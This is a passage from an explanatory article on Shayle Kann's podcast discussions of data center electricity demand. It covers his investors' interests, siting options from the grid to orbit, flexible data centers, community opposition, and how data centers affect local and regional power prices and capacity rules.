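This kind of analysis is better at raising suspicion than at settling questions. A company can profit from a claim that is true, and the hyperscalers' interests are so mixed that they could explain almost any statement. Companies' spending is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Mathew noted that a hyperscaler might put down a few million dollars to reserve equipment for a $50 billion data center, then walk away. He suggested watching the price of land with power near major cities. If such sites stopped selling at a premium, the shortage of power would no longer be a good excuse for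 slow growth.

### Kann's own interests

Mathew's list did not include venture capitalists, and neither man brought up Kann's position. Utilities have backed his firm, which has invested in Emerald AI, and a long shortage would help all of them. Janous used Form Energy, another of the firm's investments, as an example of what his proposed tariff could pay for. Emerald's chief executive came on Catalyst in April 2026, soon after the firm invested, and discussed topics including how the watt-bit spread was making flexible data centers profitable.

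The show's sponsors have similar interests. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate power on site, sponsored the episode with Mathew. In its advertisement, Bloom said that AI data centers "can't wait years for grid power". Kann and Mathew did not discuss fuel cells, but Bloom also sponsored the episode with Ontiveros, whose advertised topics included fuel cell orders. Another regular sponsor, EnergyHub, sells software that utilities use to manage demand when the grid is strained.

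Kann is open about much of this. He names his employer at the start of the show, and the notes to the Emerald episode mentioned the investment. When he interviewed the head of Electric Hydrogen, the notes disclosed his seat on its board and his firm's stake. Listeners can therefore allow for his interests, but they can't tell from these disclosures which guests or questions he might have chosen without those interests.

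His broadcasts are the better evidence in his favor. He gave Koomey most of an hour to argue that the boom in demand would fade, and in October 2025 he and a colleague discussed what could turn the shortage into a glut. He also predicted that the grid would add more generation than Ontiveros expected, which made the problem sound smaller, and someone trying to promote scarcity would not do that. His view that the wires are the tighter limit is more convenient for him, because Emerald's product is meant to fit more data centers onto existing wires.

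## Kann's views on where to build data centers and why communities oppose them

In a podcast episode published by Latitude Media in early 2026, Kann and Jake Elder, a research colleague at EIP, compared four ways to build new data centers: on the grid, at the "edge", off the grid and in orbit. They assumed that demand for computing would keep growing and that no leap in efficiency would cut the power it needs. Kann said that each option had advocates but that he had never seen anyone compare all four.

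At the end, Elder guessed how the world's computing would divide among them in ten years, and Kann adjusted the guess.

| Option | Main constraint | Elder's guess | Kann's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grid-connected sites | New power lines and local consent | 50–60% | Slightly less |
| Edge (under about 50 MW) | Finding enough small sites | About 15% | Less |
| Off-grid | Reliable power without a grid | 10–15% | More |
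| Orbital | Rocket launches and repairs | 5–10% | None |

These numbers are rough, and they add up to 100 percent only at the top of every range. Kann also said his answer would depend on the world's total computing capacity. Five percent in orbit would be 15 GW if the total were 300 GW, but 500 GW if it were 10,000 GW.

### Large sites on the grid

Kann and Elder both expect developers to build as many large grid-connected sites as they can. Elder said new transmission took five to seven years in many markets. Kann thought that was about right for gas turbines, but said a new line between regions took "essentially infinite years" because the United States had almost stopped building such lines. He also thought people underestimated local opposition.

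Many developers are installing their own generators. Kann mentioned a report that counted about 50 GW of behind-the-meter generation in development at data centers. He said the amount at off-grid sites was close to zero, though some readers thought all 50 GW was off-grid. Nearly all of these sites have a grid connection or plan to get one, and use the generators as "bridge power" until then.

### Small sites at the edge

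Edge computing can mean anything from a chip in a car to a regional data center of 15 to 30 MW. It appeals partly because it could use pockets of grid capacity too small for a large site. A commercial property might have a 5 MW connection and need only 2 MW, so a developer could add 3 MW of computing without waiting for an upgrade. But it would take a hundred of these sites to match one 300 MW data center. Elder pointed out that many candidate sites would not work out. If one in five did, the developer would have to investigate 500.

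Kann accepts that this could be faster than waiting for one big connection, but he wants to see someone do it. He doubts the other two arguments for edge computing. One is latency, the delay between a request and its answer. Self-driving cars are the usual example, but Waymo's cars make their driving decisions on board, and Kann understands that a distant data center is fast enough for most other uses. The other argument is cost. A small site might get its land for free, but land is a tiny part of a data center's cost. Chips, buildings and labor cost far more, and Kann expects a 300 MW site to be cheaper per unit of computing.

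Ben Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was more optimistic in an earlier episode from Latitude Media. Training a large model requires huge numbers of chips that constantly exchange results, so it is best done in one place. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, often needs only one to eight chips in a single machine. Lee guessed that 80 percent of inference could move out of large data centers within ten years, almost all of it to edge sites.

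Lee's 80 percent is not directly comparable with Elder's 15 percent, because Lee left out training and counted any site under 100 MW as edge. Lee also said his forecast might be wrong if demand for training levels off, because large data centers would then have spare chips and it would be hard to justify building small sites for inference.

Kann asked Lee whether it would be easier to find one gigawatt site near Dallas or ten sites of 100 MW. Kann thought the single site was probably still easier, but that this could change as gigawatt sites ran out. He and Elder later tried for months to persuade themselves that edge computing would be big, but failed.

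### Off-grid before space

An off-grid data center doesn't have to wait for a grid connection and can be built almost anywhere. Elder cited a study by Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids that found room for more than 1,000 GW of such sites in the American Southwest.

Off-grid data centers are hard to run reliably. When a generator fails or a customer's demand jumps, the rest of the grid compensates. An off-grid site has to do that itself, and has to restart on its own after a blackout. Elder and Kann had seen early data from off-grid sites, most of them waiting for a grid connection, and Elder said their uptime was below 90 percent. A site with 90 percent uptime is down for more than 36 days a year. Cloud companies usually aim for 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

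Kann expects engineers to solve at least part of this, and he thinks some AI work can tolerate interruptions. Starting early also makes up for a lot of downtime. Over five years, a site that starts at once and runs 90 percent of the time does four and a half years of computing, while a site that has no downtime but waits three years for the grid does two. Elder worried that the outages would be unpredictable and could ruin long training runs, which might put off anyone financing a $10 billion project. Extra generators and batteries would help, but at a significant cost.

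Neither Kann nor Elder believes Elon Musk's prediction that orbital data centers, which his company SpaceX wants to build, will be the cheapest source of computing within three or four years. Solar panels in orbit get almost constant sunlight, but Elder put energy at only 5 to 15 percent of an AI data center's cost, so even free power would save little. Getting rid of heat is hard in a vacuum, and Elder estimated that a one-gigawatt station would need about four square kilometers of panels and radiators. Kann was more concerned about repairs, since technicians at data centers on Earth are always replacing failed chips.

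Kann argued for trying off-grid sites first because they need more turbines, transformers and batteries, whereas orbital ones need a great many launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket. He thought it seemed possible to build factories for another 200 GW of turbines a year. When Elder doubted that the public would accept so much gas, Kann suggested solar with storage, geothermal or nuclear power instead, and asked whether those were so much crazier than five Starship launches a day. Elder thought chips would probably run out first, which would also make it less urgent to put data centers in orbit.

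### Data center flexibility

The existing grid could serve more data centers if they were flexible about when they used power. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. In *The rise of flexible data centers*, an April 2026 Latitude Media episode, Varun Sivaram said more than 100 GW of spare capacity could serve data centers willing to cut their use for perhaps 50 to 200 hours a year. Sivaram runs Emerald AI, a software company in which EIP had just invested.

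An operator can slow a job down, give it fewer chips or run the chips more slowly, as Sivaram explained in Latitude Media's *The mechanics of data center flexibility*. It can also delay work that nobody is waiting for, or send requests to another region. Sivaram cited a March 2026 paper, co-written by Emerald's chief scientist, that found AI workloads could use 18 to 55 percent less power.

Emerald had run five demonstrations by then. In London, its software cut power by 30 or 40 percent to offset the surge when soccer fans switch on their kettles at halftime, and responded within seconds to a lightning-strike scenario. In a test with Oracle, it moved requests from Virginia to Chicago during a winter peak. A test in Portland, Oregon, dealt with a heat wave. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company selling the software, and running a demonstration is easier than serving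 paying customers for years. A better test will be a 96 MW data center, designed to be flexible, that Emerald is building in Virginia with Nvidia and others. S&P Global (2025) reported in October that it would open in the first half of 2026. By April, Sivaram was saying it would open "later this year".

Kann thinks it rarely makes sense for a data center to slow down to save on its electricity bill, because computing is worth much more than the power it uses. A larger or earlier grid connection is a much better reward for slowing down. Sivaram gave the example of a 200 MW data center that gets to expand to 230 MW a year early. If it cuts its power by 30 percent for 200 hours, it gives up 13,800 MWh of computing. The extra 30 MW provides about 263,000 MWh over the year, or 19 times as much.

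According to Sivaram, the main obstacle is that utilities rarely offer this trade. Most sell only service that guarantees power at all times. Kann noted that batteries create a need for flexibility too. A 200 MW data center running at full power on a 200 MW connection has no power left to charge a battery.

### Grievances and values

A developer needs local permission even where the grid has spare capacity. Kann discussed the backlash against data centers in a late summer 2026 episode from Latitude Media with Brian Janous, the developer who coined the term "watt-bit spread". Janous said communities had gone from eagerly welcoming data centers to angrily opposing them. Part of the reason is how fast developers want to build. Microsoft took almost 20 years to build roughly a gigawatt in Quincy, Washington, and developers now propose to build that much in 18 months.

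Kann distinguished two kinds of opposition. Some people object to higher electricity rates, water use or pollution, and a developer can respond by moving the site, changing the design or paying for grid upgrades. Others object to AI itself and the companies behind it, and would still object if the data center lowered their rates and used no water. "You can't redesign your way out of a values fight," Kann said. Janous had met residents who listened to his facts and told him they didn't believe them.

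Roughly 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to a Gallup survey cited in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Many cities and towns have passed moratoriums or fought projects.

The reasons people give for opposing data centers fit the values explanation less well. Andy Lubershane, EIP's head of research, said the top three in the Gallup survey were water, energy use and electricity prices, all of which are negotiable in Kann's terms. But when Kann asked friends and family how they would feel if a data center used little water or lowered their rates, they did not trust the companies, utilities or politicians who would make those promises. The sample was tiny and informal, but it suggests that distrust can make even a practical complaint hard to settle.

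Kann proposed an experiment in which a small utility would offer a gigawatt site and a fast connection to any company willing to pay enough to cut every customer's bill by, say, 25 percent. He wanted to see whether a company would accept. If residents still opposed the data center, price was probably never their main objection.

### Local and national electricity prices

In Latitude Media's *Do data centers really increase electricity prices?*, Lubershane argued that the answer varies by location. An average rate is a utility's total cost divided by the electricity it sells. A data center adds to both, so rates fall if it pays for the costs it adds and part of the cost of the existing system.

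A utility that spends $1 billion a year to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours spends an average of 10 cents on each. A 200 MW data center running constantly adds about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it costs $150 million a year, the average falls to 9.8 cents.

If the national rush to build data centers makes equipment and fuel more expensive and raises the utility's original costs by 5 percent, its average rate becomes 10.2 cents. A neighboring utility with the same original costs but no data center ends up at 10.5 cents. Customers of both utilities pay more than before, but those with the data center pay less than their neighbors. Kann pointed out that these customers might not give the data center any credit, because people compare a bill with last year's and not with what it might have been.

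Lubershane said transformers, switchgear and basic power lines had roughly doubled in price, and gas plants cost two to three times as much as before. Since about two-thirds of utilities' spending goes on maintaining and strengthening the existing grid, these increases affect customers everywhere. Lubershane called data centers the biggest of many factors behind the surge in demand, and Kann added that tariffs, inflation and gas exports were also pushing up electricity prices. Kann concluded that anyone worried about power prices should want data centers in their own utility's territory, provided the utility negotiates well. He thinks utilities now "hold all the cards" and can insist on terms that keep local rates flat or lower them.

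The evidence for a local benefit is fairly good up to 2024. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimated that each doubling of a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity rates by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024. Companies may choose states where power is already cheap, which would make data centers appear to lower rates more than they do. To account for this, the researchers used the 1947 interstate highway plan. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways and attract data centers, but the plan should have no direct effect on today's power prices.

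The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 12.1 percent, and it was half as large from 2019 on. EPRI is also one of Emerald's partners, so it is not entirely independent. But *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review of earlier studies by the consultancy E3, also found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past.

Conditions have since changed. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse because of shortages of turbines and transformers, or if data centers use less power than utilities built for. *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that residential electricity prices in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, rose by over 13 percent in a year.

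Lubershane's account also leaves out the regional market. Utilities on the same grid buy power at linked wholesale prices, so a data center in one territory can raise costs in the next, however well its own utility negotiates. Data centers were responsible for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions at PJM, the eastern grid operator, according to PJM's market monitor (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Their share of all wholesale costs was smaller, at 9 percent for the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026).

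In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for Texas. They modeled what would happen if developers built all 38.9 GW of data centers they had announced for 2030. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which would add about $16 to the monthly bill of a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68 percent of the increase, and new transmission would cause the rest.

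Developers will probably not build everything they announce, but the model suggests that building a quarter of it would cause about 60 percent of the wholesale increase. A household in Texas or the PJM region could therefore lose more from the regional build-out than it gains from a nearby data center. Kann's advice may still make sense for a single town, which will pay the regional costs anyway, but it doesn't work for the region as a whole.

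Evidence for the national effect is weaker. The Dallas Fed estimated that the build-out could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030, but called its analysis tentative. Residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, but the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* attributes this to several causes, including data centers, storm damage, volatile fuel prices and regulation.

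### Bring-your-own-capacity

Politicians have responded to the backlash with bring-your-own-capacity rules, under which a data center must pay for the new generating capacity it needs. Kann and Janous complained that it was often unclear whether the capacity had to be on site. Janous prefers to keep it on the grid. In Oklahoma his company is arranging wind, solar and storage for a small city utility, which will deliver the power to a data center.

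Kann thinks forcing data centers to generate their own power on site would make the national problem worse. Someone from the turbine maker GE Vernova told him of a one-gigawatt data center that needed 2.6 GW of generators, batteries and other equipment because it had to provide its own backup in case of breakdowns. That is 1.6 GW of extra equipment from the same strained suppliers. The figure is secondhand and somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it includes batteries and because a grid needs spare plants too. But the reasoning is sound, and Kann agreed that such a site might push up prices elsewhere without raising local rates.

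Building power plants near data centers can still help if both stay on the grid. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants beside the Texas data centers, the increase in household costs fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the grid needed far less new transmission. But when they raised the price of the plants by 25 percent, the model went back to building many more power lines.

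PJM's proposed rule is close to what Janous wants. Chilsen (2026) explains in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* that new customers of 50 MW or more could sign contracts for capacity elsewhere. From June 2027, PJM would stop buying capacity at auction for those without their own, and would cut their power when the grid was short of supply. The rule would make flexibility compulsory for some data centers, whereas Sivaram wants utilities to reward it.

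PJM sent the plan to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for approval in August 2026. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor were still asking PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Capacity rules also do not determine who pays for new power lines. Advocates from five states complained in July that FERC had failed to address this (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

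### The argument over empty land

Kann would build data centers off-grid if communities keep refusing large grid-connected sites. Janous objected that this would not remove the biggest barrier, because an off-grid data center still needs land, permits and a community that will accept it. Kann replied that without the grid, "you can go anywhere", and that the country had plenty of empty places, such as the deserts of the Southwest. Janous was not convinced, and thought companies that didn't care about location might build in Mexico or elsewhere abroad.

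Kann is probably right that fewer neighbors would mean fewer objections, but the power source also matters. He had recently watched a video of a hearing in a Texas town where a resident opposed a data center mainly because of the pollution from its gas generators. An off-grid site that runs on gas would have the same problem. One that runs mostly on solar would need much more land and many batteries, though the land may be easy to find in an empty desert.
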